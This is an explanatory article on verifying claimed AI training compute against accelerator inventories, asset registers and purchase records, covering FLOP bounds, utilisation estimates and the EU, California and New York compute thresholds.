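# Checking Claimed AI Training Compute Against Accelerator Inventories and Asset Registers

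## What is being compared when a compute claim is checked against hardware records?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Some developers state this number for their own models, and regulators and independent researchers estimate it for others. Almost nobody outside the company can watch the training itself, but the machines that do it are expensive physical objects, and companies keep records of buying, installing and disposing of them. Checking a compute claim against hardware records means using those records to work out whether the machines could have performed the stated number of operations in the time available.

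### The machines and the units

The machines in question are accelerators, chips built for AI calculation. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. Google designs its own, called TPUs, and Amazon has a line called Trainium.

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in a format with a movable decimal point. An amount of computing work is measured in FLOP, while FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs per second. Nvidia's H100 chip, launched in 2022, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, which are each stored as 16 binary digits. Running at that speed without a pause, a single H100 would need about 320 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, so developers run thousands of accelerators together.

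No chip sustains its peak speed through a real training run. Utilisation is the share of that peak speed achieved on useful training calculations. In one worked example in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the developer of a small language model reported 370,000 hours of H100 time. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and estimates the training compute at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

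Large fleets usually mix several types of chip, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) defines its version as the peak number of dense 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divided by the same figure for the H100 and multiplied by the number of chips. ("Dense" means that the chip doesn't skip zeros.) Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s amount to about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures only capacity, so a fleet has the same number of H100-equivalents whether it is training a model or idle. Converting the unit back into FLOP also depends on precision, because an H100 performs roughly twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

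Developers can use the same accelerators for very different purposes. A final training run produces a particular released model. It includes post-training, the later stage in which the developer adjusts the model with selected examples, feedback and reinforcement learning. Research compute is a much broader category that includes final training runs, experiments, synthetic data generation (using one model to produce training material for another) and work on models that the developer never releases. Inference means running a finished model, either for customers or inside the company. Asset lists do not normally separate these uses, but most compute claims cover only the final training run or something close to it.

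### Where the claims come from

A developer can arrive at a training compute figure by two routes, and the European Commission accepts either. The architecture-based route starts from the design of the model. For many large language models, training compute is approximately

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training text, counted again each time the model passes over them). The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens therefore took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The hardware-based route starts from the developer's own logs of how many chips it used, for how long, and at what speed and utilisation.

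An architecture-based compute figure contains no chip count, so purchase records or an asset register provide separate evidence about it. A hardware-based figure already includes a chip count, which can be checked directly against those records. In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, list agreement between measurement methods as one possible way to verify a declared training run. They also note that compute is hard to estimate for complex model designs and that the field needs standard methods.

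Outside estimates of a developer's computing capacity are rougher. Epoch AI notes that developers rarely disclose which accelerators they have available, so it often infers their capacity from electrical power and spending. It reports ranges meant to contain the true value with 90% probability, and acknowledges that they involve some guesswork. Because these ranges cover a developer's whole capacity, estimating the compute used for one model also requires an assumption about how much of that capacity the model used.

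### Why the number matters in law

Training compute has legal consequences because lawmakers needed a way to identify the most capable models early. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that it was the most suitable measure then available because it correlates with a model's capabilities and risks. The Commission also considers it practical because it combines the size of the model and the amount of training data into one number that developers can estimate fairly easily, though the Commission calls it an imperfect proxy.

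The European Union has the lowest of the three thresholds that matter here. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, keeps that figure after the 2026 amendments, though the Commission can change it. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and intrusion. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

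The Act also requires developers to document the computational resources they used in training, for example as a number of FLOP, along with the training time (*AI Act Documents*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Commission's AI Office can request this documentation, but the public has no general right to see it. The Commission asks only for an estimate that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold.

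California and New York set the threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, as revised in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same threshold and counting rule. The governor signed the revision on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

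Both states require a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model. The report must include the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not a compute figure. An outsider therefore learns at most that the developer puts the model's compute above 10^26. A developer that publishes no report is in effect claiming that its model falls below that threshold or outside the definition of a frontier model for some other reason, and again there is no figure to check.

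California's legislature requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions. One factor the department must consider is whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

### How a claim can be wrong

A developer may understate its training compute to appear to fall below a legal threshold or to look efficient. Hardware records are weak evidence against such a claim. If a developer claims 8 × 10^24 FLOP and its machines could have performed 10^27 in the period, the records are compatible with the claim, but they would be equally compatible with a true figure of 5 × 10^25. The records are decisive only when the fleet is small. If all the accelerators available to the developer, running at full speed throughout the period, could not have reached 10^25 FLOP, the model is below the European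 threshold, provided that the list of accelerators is complete and no training took place earlier or elsewhere.

A claim may overstate the compute used, for example because a company wants to impress investors or an outside analyst has overestimated the size of the model. Hardware records are most useful for checking this kind of error, because they set an upper bound on the training compute that the listed hardware could have performed in a stated period. If a claim exceeds that bound, either the claim is wrong or some hardware is missing from the list, and the checker has to find out which. The check will not detect an exaggerated claim that stays under the bound.

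The remaining error, which is less dramatic and probably easier to make, is that the claimant and the checker count different things. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on training a model, 3 × 10^24 on generating private synthetic data for it, and 2 × 10^25 on experiments along the way. Counting only the operations that directly updated the model's parameters gives 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission's cumulative rule also counts the synthetic data, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, enough to cross the threshold. Research compute includes the experiments as well, for a total of 3.1 × 10^25. All three figures are correct, but a checker who compared the first with the last would find them almost a factor of four apart.

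The legal definitions differ in just this way:

| Computation | European Union (10^25) | California and New York (10^26) |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Included | Included |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included | Included |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Included, even for discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | Need not be included | Not mentioned |
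| Evaluations and safety testing | Need not be included | Not mentioned |
| Training a parent model whose outputs teach a smaller one | Need not be included | Not mentioned |

If a developer generates 100 synthetic data samples and keeps the best 10 for training, the European Commission asks the developer to count the computation used to generate all 100. The developer may leave this computation out if the synthetic data is publicly accessible. The Commission also excludes recomputation, a technique in which chips repeat some calculations during training to save memory. The chips still perform those operations, so even a perfect log of their activity would show more computation than the reportable total.

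A checker has to establish which rule produced the claimed number before comparing anything. A model card that gives only a FLOP figure may not show which rule was used.

### The records and who holds them

Several kinds of record bear on the hardware side:

- Purchase records are the orders, invoices and delivery notes for chips and servers, and both the buyer and the seller keep them.
- A fixed-asset register is a company's itemised list of its long-lived assets, with their cost, location and dates of service, and the finance department of the company that owns the machines maintains it.
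- Depreciation schedules show how that company spreads the cost of each asset over the years it expects to use it, and they normally sit with the same department.
- Leases and cloud contracts set out what capacity one company rents from another, and each party has a copy.
- Serial-number lists identify individual chips or servers, and manufacturers and data-centre operators hold them.
- Physical counts record what someone found on going through a data centre, and the operator, an auditor or an inspector holds the result.

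Outsiders seldom see these hardware records, apart from the totals in published accounts. The developer does not always hold them either. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, as of 2026, mostly use capacity rented from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, so much of the hardware behind their models should appear in other companies' registers. Google, by contrast, owns a great deal of hardware that its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, cannot use, because Google rents it out or uses it for other work.

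These records are useful because people made most of them for other reasons, such as paying suppliers and preparing accounts, and because companies with no stake in the compute claim hold some of them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* argues more broadly for checking compute, because large-scale training needs physical equipment that inspectors can detect and count, and few companies own enough of it. The board lists the total number of AI chips in use among the things outsiders could verify, and it does not regard self-reporting as a substitute for outside verification.

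Even a perfect asset register shows only that a company had the chips, not what it used them for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, separates checking the uses of compute that a party declares from ruling out uses that it does not declare. Its main proposals rely on security features inside chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work, most of which can yield evidence of what the chips were doing. A register gives more limited help with undeclared uses, by showing how much capacity the company has to account for.

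A hardware list has to pass two tests before a compute claim can be checked against it. An existence test checks that the listed items are physically present. A completeness test checks that machines known to exist are on the list. This is harder because the checker has to start from something other than the list. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that a developer can rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction. The accelerators will then appear in a register that the checker may have no right to see.

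## How does a list of accelerators become an upper bound on training compute?

Suppose a checker has a list of a developer's accelerators that has passed both tests, so that every chip on it exists and no chip is missing. For each type of chip, the checker multiplies the number of chips by the peak speed of one chip and by the number of seconds those chips were in service, and then adds up the results:

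B = Σ Nᵢ × Hᵢ × tᵢ

Here B is the upper bound in FLOP, Nᵢ is the number of chips of type i, Hᵢ is their peak speed in FLOP/s and tᵢ is their time in service during the period. The bound holds because no chip can work faster than its peak speed or for longer than it has been in service. Idle time, breakdowns and work on other models can only reduce the actual training compute.

The hardware-based method in the European Commission's guidelines uses the same ingredients and one more:

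C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, L is the duration in seconds and U is the utilisation. If the developer used several types of chip, H is their average peak speed, weighted by the number of each type. If the number of chips changed during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. N counts only the chips that worked on the model, whereas the bound counts every chip on the list and sets utilisation at 100%.

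Multiplying B by a realistic utilisation gives an estimate of what the whole fleet could have achieved. Unlike B, this estimate is not a limit, because a well-run job may exceed the assumed utilisation. Erben and colleagues call such a figure an "upper bound", calculating it from a cloud customer's peak capacity, available time and assumed average utilisation. It is an upper bound only if the assumed utilisation is at least as high as the real one.

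When an input is uncertain, the safe choice is the value that gives the higher bound. If B is too low, a checker may reject a true claim or clear a model that crossed a legal threshold. Overestimating B only weakens the check, letting some exaggerated claims pass.

### A worked example

Take a fleet of 100,000 H100s that is in service for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. At the dense 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the bound is

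100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 7,776,000 ≈ 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP

At 40% utilisation the estimate is 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Both figures are above the 10^26 threshold in California and New York, but the bound moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Upper bound (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 16-bit operations, 90 days | 7.7 × 10^26 |
| Half of the operations in 8-bit | 1.0 × 10^27 |
| All operations in 8-bit | 1.5 × 10^27 |
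| 16-bit, fleet grows from 40,000 to 100,000 chips | 5.4 × 10^26 |
| 16-bit, 120 days | 1.0 × 10^27 |
| 16-bit, one year | 3.1 × 10^27 |

### Which peak speed to use

A chip's peak speed is calculated. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) derive it for the H100 in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*. The chip has 132 processing blocks that can each perform 4,096 operations on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle, and the circuits that perform them run at up to 1.83 billion cycles per second. Multiplying these figures gives 989.4 trillion FLOP/s.

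Real chips do not hold that clock rate under heavy load. When Pedersen and colleagues ran a large 16-bit matrix multiplication continuously on an H100, the chip's power and heat management kept the clock at an average of 1.35 billion cycles per second, about 74% of the maximum. Even if the chip had been fully used in every cycle, it would have fallen about a quarter short of its theoretical peak.

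Assuming the wrong numerical precision can instead make the bound too low. The H100's 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak, and the Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, regardless of precision. A checker who applies the 16-bit rate to a fleet that trained in 8-bit therefore gets a bound half as high as it should be. In 2025, Erben and colleagues described 16-bit training as the norm, at least among publicly disclosed runs, so this was a smaller concern then. Pedersen and colleagues have since monitored a training run that mixed 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit operations on 6,144 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, whose theoretical 4-bit peak is four times their 16-bit peak.

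Training mostly in 4-bit arithmetic has already come close to exceeding a 16-bit bound. Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, used it to train language models with 8 billion parameters. One version processed 37,200 tokens per second per chip, compared with 18,800 for ordinary 16-bit training on the same type of chip. Its utilisation was 86.3% when measured against the 16-bit peak. A somewhat faster version would pass 100%, meaning that the chips would perform more operations than the supposed upper bound allows.

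Lower precision usually raises actual training speed by less than it raises peak speed. *LLMQ (2025)*, a study of training on consumer graphics cards, found that 8-bit arithmetic made training about 50% faster for large enough models, although it doubles the peak speed. This is a reason to expect the true total to be well below an 8-bit bound, but the bound must still use the full 8-bit rate.

If the developer's logs show how much work it did at each precision, a tighter calculation is possible. Pedersen and colleagues divide the total number of operations by the time they would take at full speed. For two formats this gives

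H = (F₁ + F₂) / (F₁/H₁ + F₂/H₂)

where F₁ and F₂ are the numbers of operations in each format and H₁ and H₂ are the corresponding peak speeds. An H100 that performs half of its operations in 8-bit and half in 16-bit has an effective peak of about 1.32 × 10^15 FLOP/s. An asset register contains nothing about precision, so a checker who has only the register must assume the fastest format in which the chip could have trained the model.

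Sparsity can also make published ratings misleading. Some Nvidia chips can skip half of the multiplications in a calculation if half of the model's parameters, in a regular pattern, are zero. Nvidia's data sheets often give ratings that count the skipped operations as if the chip had performed them, which doubles the number. The H100's 16-bit rating with sparsity, about 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, is the same as its 8-bit rating without sparsity, so a checker can't tell from the number alone which rating it is. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only operations on parameters that are not zero, which means using the rating without sparsity, called the dense rating. Using the sparse rating by mistake doubles the upper bound, which makes the check weaker but doesn't make the bound too low.

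Small rounding errors matter more in a bound than in an estimate. One of the Commission's examples uses 300 trillion FLOP/s for Nvidia's older A100 chip, whose 16-bit peak is 312 trillion. That difference is harmless in an estimate with a 30% error margin, but it would make a bound 4% too low. Nvidia also sells the H100 in versions with different speeds, so if an entry reads only "H100", the bound should use the fastest version's rating.

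### How long the chips were in service

Fleets grow during training. Suppose a list drawn up at the end of the 90 days shows 100,000 chips, but only 40,000 were running at the start, another 30,000 entered service after 30 days, and the last 30,000 after 60 days. The fleet then ran for 6.3 million chip-days instead of 9 million, and the bound falls by 30% to 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

A checker who doesn't know when the chips arrived can apply the closing number to the whole period. This gives a loose but safe upper bound as long as the company didn't sell or scrap any chips during the period, since the closing list would omit those chips and any training done on them still counts. Applying the opening number gives 3.1 × 10^26, which is too low. Using in-service dates can also make the bound too low if engineers train on new machines before the finance department records them as ready for use, so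 delivery dates are safer.

The start of training is often harder to establish than the size of the fleet. Erben and colleagues estimate that most leading training runs last two to four months, and they consider runs longer than a year unlikely. If a checker knows only when the model came out, the cautious assumption is a year of training, which raises the bound in the example to four times its 90-day value.

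Even a year may be too short a period under the European rules. When a developer starts from the parameters of an existing model, or merges several models, the Commission asks it to include the compute used to train those earlier parameters. The total for a model released in 2026 may therefore include operations from 2024, performed on chips that have since left the register or that belonged to another company. The period has to begin with the first work that counts towards the claim, or the bound will be too low. Hardware missing from every list has the same effect, and checking the arithmetic will not reveal the omission.

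### What utilisation developers achieve

Every estimate depends on utilisation, though the upper bound does not. For a language model, utilisation is the tokens processed per second multiplied by the operations needed per token, divided by the chips' combined peak speed. Engineers call this model FLOPs utilisation.

The Commission's formula refers to "GPU utilisation", which is also what common monitoring software calls its reading of how busy a chip is. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation (2026)* points out that this reading can stay high while model FLOPs utilisation falls, because a chip waiting for data from memory still registers as busy. A developer that put this reading into the formula would overstate its training compute.

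The Commission assumes 50% in its examples, and Erben and colleagues give a range of 20% to 60%, taken from a 2022 analysis. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI (2026)* recommends aiming for more than 40%. Recent measurements are often lower:

- The *Beam Model Technical Report (2026)* gives 21% for pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training, on Nvidia B300 chips running steadily. The average falls to 18% when it includes slow steps after restarts.
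- *Neurograf v1 (2026)*, which describes five Romanian language models trained on four H100s, reports 12% for the smallest model, about 51% for the two middle-sized ones above a billion parameters and 42% for the largest.
- Pedersen and colleagues found an average of 25% across 608 training jobs, which ran on between 8 and 5,888 H100s in August and September 2025. In a separate review of several large internal clusters, training utilisation averaged about 20%, well below the 35% to 50% that they describe as healthy.

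None of these measures a leading developer's largest run, where engineers have the strongest reason to tune the system, but they suggest that 40% is a generous assumption for an ordinary fleet. At 20%, the estimate for the 100,000 H100s drops to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Cluster size is one reason for low utilisation. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, exchanging data between 64 chips takes up roughly 10% to 15% of their time, and dividing a model into four successive stages can leave chips idle for another 15% to 25%. On a cluster of 512 chips, poor placement of the work can slow training by a factor of two or three. But utilisation doesn't fall steadily as the number of chips grows. In the data from Pedersen and colleagues, it averaged 17% for jobs on 768 chips, 35% on 1,024 and 14% on 5,888. Very small models can also have low utilisation, because fixed delays take up a large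 part of each short training step.

Utilisation also depends on the type of training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for pre-training on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. For reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of its time generating answers, they assume 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. At 5% utilisation, the same number of operations takes eight times as many chip-hours as at 40%.

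Published percentages are not always comparable. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training (2026)* measures all its runs against the B300's 16-bit peak, including those that use 8-bit arithmetic. Multiplying one of those percentages by the 8-bit peak would give twice the correct number of operations. Percentages also depend on which work is counted. *Innata-0 (2026)* reports 25% for a video-generating model when it counts only the network in training, and 31% for the same chips and hours when it also counts a fixed network that compresses the video first.

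Reported utilisation is sometimes wrong. One job in the Pedersen study, on 288 chips, reported 54%, among the highest in the fleet, while counters built into the chips indicated 26%. The training software had assumed that parts of the model worked with wider blocks of data than they did, so it overcounted operations by a factor of about three. Correcting this lowered the reported figure to 18%. A hardware-based compute claim using the original figure would have been about three times too high, even with a perfect record of chips and hours.

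### Running the calculation backwards

The same formula gives the number of chips that a claimed amount of compute would require:

N = C / (H × t × U)

Training with 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,500 H100s at 40% utilisation, or about 65,000 at 20%. A checker can use these figures to judge whether a claim is plausible, but a claim from a developer with fewer chips could still be true if its utilisation was higher. The strict minimum, at 100% utilisation, is about 13,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic or 6,500 in 8-bit.

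Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, uses the strict version in a proposal for enforcing rules on large training runs. He assumes that a developer can divide the work perfectly and run every chip at full speed, so that an inspector will not underestimate what a small fleet can do. He calculates that 314 H100s could perform 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, just under the European threshold.

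The method can be applied to Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta. Erben and colleagues report that Meta used 16,384 H100s and that the architecture-based formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Those chips would need 27 days at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, or 68 days at 40% utilisation. Since 68 days is within the usual training time of two to four months, the chip count and the compute figure are consistent.

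### Which claims a bound can refute

A claim can exceed the bound because it is false, because the list is incomplete, or because the checker chose too short a period or too low a peak speed. Suppose someone claims 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP for the example fleet of 100,000 H100s. This is above the 90-day bound for 16-bit training but below the 8-bit bound of 1.5 × 10^27, so it could be true if the developer trained in 8-bit. A claim of 3 × 10^27 would exceed both bounds even if it were reduced by the Commission's full 30% error margin, to 2.1 × 10^27.

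Such a contradiction is stronger evidence than a disagreement between two estimates. Erben and colleagues note that hardware-based and architecture-based estimates of the same run can differ by a factor of two, which makes it hard to attribute a gap to fraud. They suggest that a regulator treat a difference of more than tenfold as implausible. The bound needs no such margin because it doesn't rely on a guess about utilisation.

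A low claim cannot contradict the bound, because the rest of the fleet may have been serving customers, training other models or standing idle. Denain and Wu found that final training runs made up less than half of research compute spending at all three companies they examined, so a large gap between the bound and the claim is normal and not a sign of concealment.

The bound can show that a model is below a threshold only if the fleet is very small. About 160 H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at full speed could reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a year. For any larger fleet, the register alone can't show whether the model stayed below that threshold.

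### Accounting for the rest of the fleet

A checker can challenge a low claim only if the developer also has to explain what the remaining chips were doing. Every hour that a chip was in service must belong somewhere, which gives an accounting identity:

total chip-hours = claimed training run + other training and experiments + inference + capacity sold to others + idle or broken time

The total comes from the hardware list, and the developer has to supply evidence for each term on the right. If the terms add up to less than the total, the most compute the developer could have left out is the missing chip-hours times 3,600 times the chip's peak speed in FLOP per second. Chip-hours are a better unit for this than FLOP. As Denain and Wu point out, experiments tend to use chips less fully than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so they take up a larger share of a fleet's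 hours than of its operations.

Shavit's proposal rests on the same idea. A developer would show that no forbidden run took place partly by proving which runs did. Each chip would save a record of the model in its memory at random moments, and the developer would have to match every record to a documented training run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of the chips. Shavit acknowledges that the same chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, that is hard to distinguish from training. Until that changes, some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would not cover them.

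For a large fleet, the accounting has to be very precise. The 100,000 H100s in the example provide 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. A run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation uses about 5.6 million of them, or 2.6%. Another 2 × 10^24 FLOP would bring the model to the European threshold and, at the same utilisation, would take only 1.4 million chip-hours, or 0.65% of the total. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures alone cut utilisation by about 1% when Meta trained Llama 3, so ordinary breakdowns could account for more capacity than the amount in dispute. With 5,000 H100s, the extra 1.4 million chip-hours would be 13% of the total, and a developer would find it much harder to hide them among the other entries.

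The checker has to verify how accelerator hours are labelled as well as how many there are. Hours that a developer records as inference may have been used to generate private synthetic data, and the Commission counts that use as training compute. To check the inference label, the checker needs to know what the model was producing and where the output went.

Companies may not have complete records of this sort even for their own use. When Pedersen and colleagues reviewed their clusters, only about 20% of the workloads, measured by chip-hours, reported utilisation. The chips' built-in counters can fill that gap without changing the training software, and across the 608 jobs they gave almost the same average as the software did. With a record of the precision used, they also give a tighter upper bound than the peak speed, because they reflect the work the chips actually performed. Repeated calculations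 and padding are counted too, so the result is still somewhat above the reportable total. The counters also have to be running during the training, since a checker cannot reconstruct their readings from an asset register afterwards.

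## What do purchase records, asset registers and serial-number lists show, and how are they reconciled?

The upper bound depends on chip counts and service dates, which companies rarely keep in one place. The purchasing department knows what it ordered, data-centre staff know what arrived, and the finance department knows what the company paid and when depreciation began. A checker has to combine their records and explain any differences.

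### The paper trail of one accelerator

Suppose a developer orders a server containing eight H100s in January. The server arrives in June and goes into service in August. The following March one of the chips fails, and the manufacturer sends a replacement. Two years later the developer sells the server. Each event should leave a document:

| Record | Who creates it | What it is evidence of | Who else may hold a matching copy |
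|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | Buyer | A commitment to buy, though nothing may have arrived yet | Seller |
| Invoice | Seller | A demand for payment for a stated quantity | Seller |
| Shipping record | Seller or carrier | Dispatch to a particular address | Carrier, and customs if the goods cross a border |
| Receiving record | Buyer's warehouse or data centre | Arrival, and the quantity accepted | Carrier, as proof of delivery |
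| Register entry | Buyer's finance department | The company treats the item as its own asset, at a stated cost | Usually nobody, though a lender may have a list |
| In-service date | Finance department, informed by engineers | Management considered the item ready for use | Usually nobody |
| Transfer | Sending and receiving sites | A move to another site or affiliate | Carrier or affiliate |
| Warranty replacement | Manufacturer and buyer | One unit took the place of another | Manufacturer |
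| Sale | Company and new owner | Control passed to someone else | New owner |
| Scrapping | Company or recycler | The item is out of use for good | Recycler, if it is an outside firm |

Errors are hardest to notice in records that have no outside copy. These include the in-service date, which a tight bound depends on. The register may also not show the failed chip, because it can list the whole server as a single entry that stays unchanged from August until the sale.

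Private companies can design invoices and receiving reports largely as they like. The US government specifies what these documents must contain for its own purchases, and its rules are a useful guide to what a careful buyer records. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *32.905 Payment documentation and process*, an invoice must include the description, quantity and unit price of the goods, and shipping details. The receiving report must include the quantity accepted, the delivery and acceptance dates, and the signature of the official responsible. Neither has to include serial numbers unless the contract requires them.

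A separate clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.245-1 Government Property* (2021), covers government property held by contractors. The contractor's records must normally include each item's part number, cost, location and disposition (what became of it). Even this clause requires the date placed in service only if the contract does, and an individual identifier only if one is available and necessary for tracking, so a developer's ordinary records may well lack both.

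### Matching the order, the delivery and the invoice

Before paying a supplier, a well-run accounts department compares the order, the receiving record and the invoice, a check accountants call a three-way match. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Accelerated payment methods* (2003) let US agencies pay small invoices early once they had matched the contract and invoice with the receipt and acceptance documents.

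Suppose a developer orders 500 eight-chip servers, the supplier bills for all 500, and only 480 arrive. The order and invoice both show 4,000 chips, but the receiving record shows 3,840. A checker should use the lower figure until the other servers arrive. Epoch AI mentions an allegation of a much larger gap, in which Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia.

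Companies use the three-way match to avoid paying for goods that never arrived. It is much less likely to reveal chips that arrived without an ordinary invoice, such as warranty replacements, equipment on loan from a manufacturer or servers that an affiliate bought. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets rules for auditors of US-listed companies, makes a related point in *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence, that the relevance of evidence depends partly on whether the auditor is testing for overstatement or understatement.

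The direction of the test therefore matters. To test existence, an auditor traces entries in the register to delivery records and machines. To test completeness, the auditor can trace a supplier's shipments to the register. The upper bound depends mainly on the completeness test.

Auditors also define completeness more narrowly than a compute checker needs. Under the PCAOB standard, accounts are complete if they include everything that belongs in them. A register of owned assets can be complete in this sense and still omit thousands of rented accelerators, so a clean audit opinion does not guarantee that the register lists all the hardware a developer could use.

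### Whose copy to trust

AS 1105 ranks evidence from a knowledgeable outside source above evidence that comes only from inside the company, and evidence that auditors obtain directly above evidence they obtain indirectly. A supplier's invoice that the developer passes on falls somewhere in between, because the developer could have altered it.

The PCAOB has tightened its rules on electronic information that a company receives from outside and gives to its auditor, such as purchase orders or shipping documents. The auditor must find out where the information came from and how the company handled it, then test whether the company changed it or test the controls that should prevent changes. The rules apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025).

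How much an auditor needs to test invoices depends on the risk. The PCAOB's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information* (2025) describes a company with many small operating expenses, each supported by a PDF invoice. The vendors are unrelated to the company, the risk of error is low, and the company stores the invoices as received. In that case, the board's staff would not object if the auditor did not separately test for tampering. Such leniency would be hard to justify for accelerator purchases, where a single invoice can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

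The simplest remedy is to ask the supplier for a written reply, which auditors call a confirmation. The right supplier may be hard to identify for Nvidia hardware, because Nvidia often sells chips to server makers, which then sell the finished servers. Nvidia's invoice may then name the server maker, so the checker needs the server maker's records to trace the chips to the developer. Broadcom, an outside firm, supplies Google's TPUs. Epoch AI used Broadcom's disclosures to estimate that Google spent about $12–13 billion on these chips in 2025.

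A supplier's records help only if the supplier is honest. In 2026 US prosecutors accused several employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of shipping Nvidia servers worth at least $500 million to China. If such an allegation is true, the supplier's paperwork is suspect, and a checker would need evidence from further along the supply chain, such as the carrier's records or the machines themselves.

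### Do the totals roll forward?

The documents described so far concern individual purchases and disposals. A roll-forward tests whether they add up over a whole period. Accountants usually draw it up in money, but a compute checker needs it in chips. The figures in this example are invented:

| Item | Chips |
|---|---|
| Held at the start | 40,000 |
| New chips received | +26,000 |
| Failed chips returned under warranty | −1,200 |
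| Warranty replacements received | +1,200 |
| Chips sold | −3,000 |
| **Held at the end** | **63,000** |
| Delivered but not yet installed | −8,000 |
| Spares | −1,000 |
| **Usable at the end** | **54,000** |

The 1,200 swaps don't change the total if the company records both the removal of each failed chip and the arrival of its replacement. If it enters the replacements but leaves the failed chips on the register, the closing figure becomes 64,200. If it removes the failed chips but doesn't enter the replacements, perhaps because they came without an invoice, the figure is 61,800. A difference of exactly 1,200 would therefore suggest an error in how the swaps were recorded.

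The upper bound should include the 3,000 sold chips as well as those usable at the end of the period, because any training on the sold chips still counts. This brings the total to 57,000 chips and, for H100s running 16-bit arithmetic over 90 days, raises the bound from 4.2 × 10^26 to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Using 57,000 is safe only if the checker has evidence that the uninstalled chips and the spares were out of use throughout the period, not just on the closing date. Without that evidence, the bound should include all 66,000 chips, which raises it to 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

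Published figures sometimes allow a rough roll-forward. According to Epoch AI, CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, disclosed that it had 53,000 GPUs at the end of 2023 and 250,000 a year later, a net increase of 197,000. Epoch treats this increase as the number of new chips, assuming that CoreWeave retired none of its older ones. If CoreWeave had retired 10,000, it would have needed 207,000 new chips to reach the same total, and the two disclosures would have been the same.

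### What accounting rules do with spares, replacements and disposals

Finance departments keep asset registers to produce correct accounts, which do not require a correct chip count. The main international rules are in the International Accounting Standards Board's *International Accounting Standard 16 Property, Plant and Equipment* (2003), which the board has amended several times. The large American cloud companies report under US GAAP instead, so a checker also has to read each company's own accounting policies.

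Under the international standard, spare parts and stand-by equipment count as fixed assets if they meet the definition of property, plant and equipment, and as inventory otherwise. The 1,000 spares in the example could therefore be missing from the fixed-asset register, even though a technician could install them within hours.

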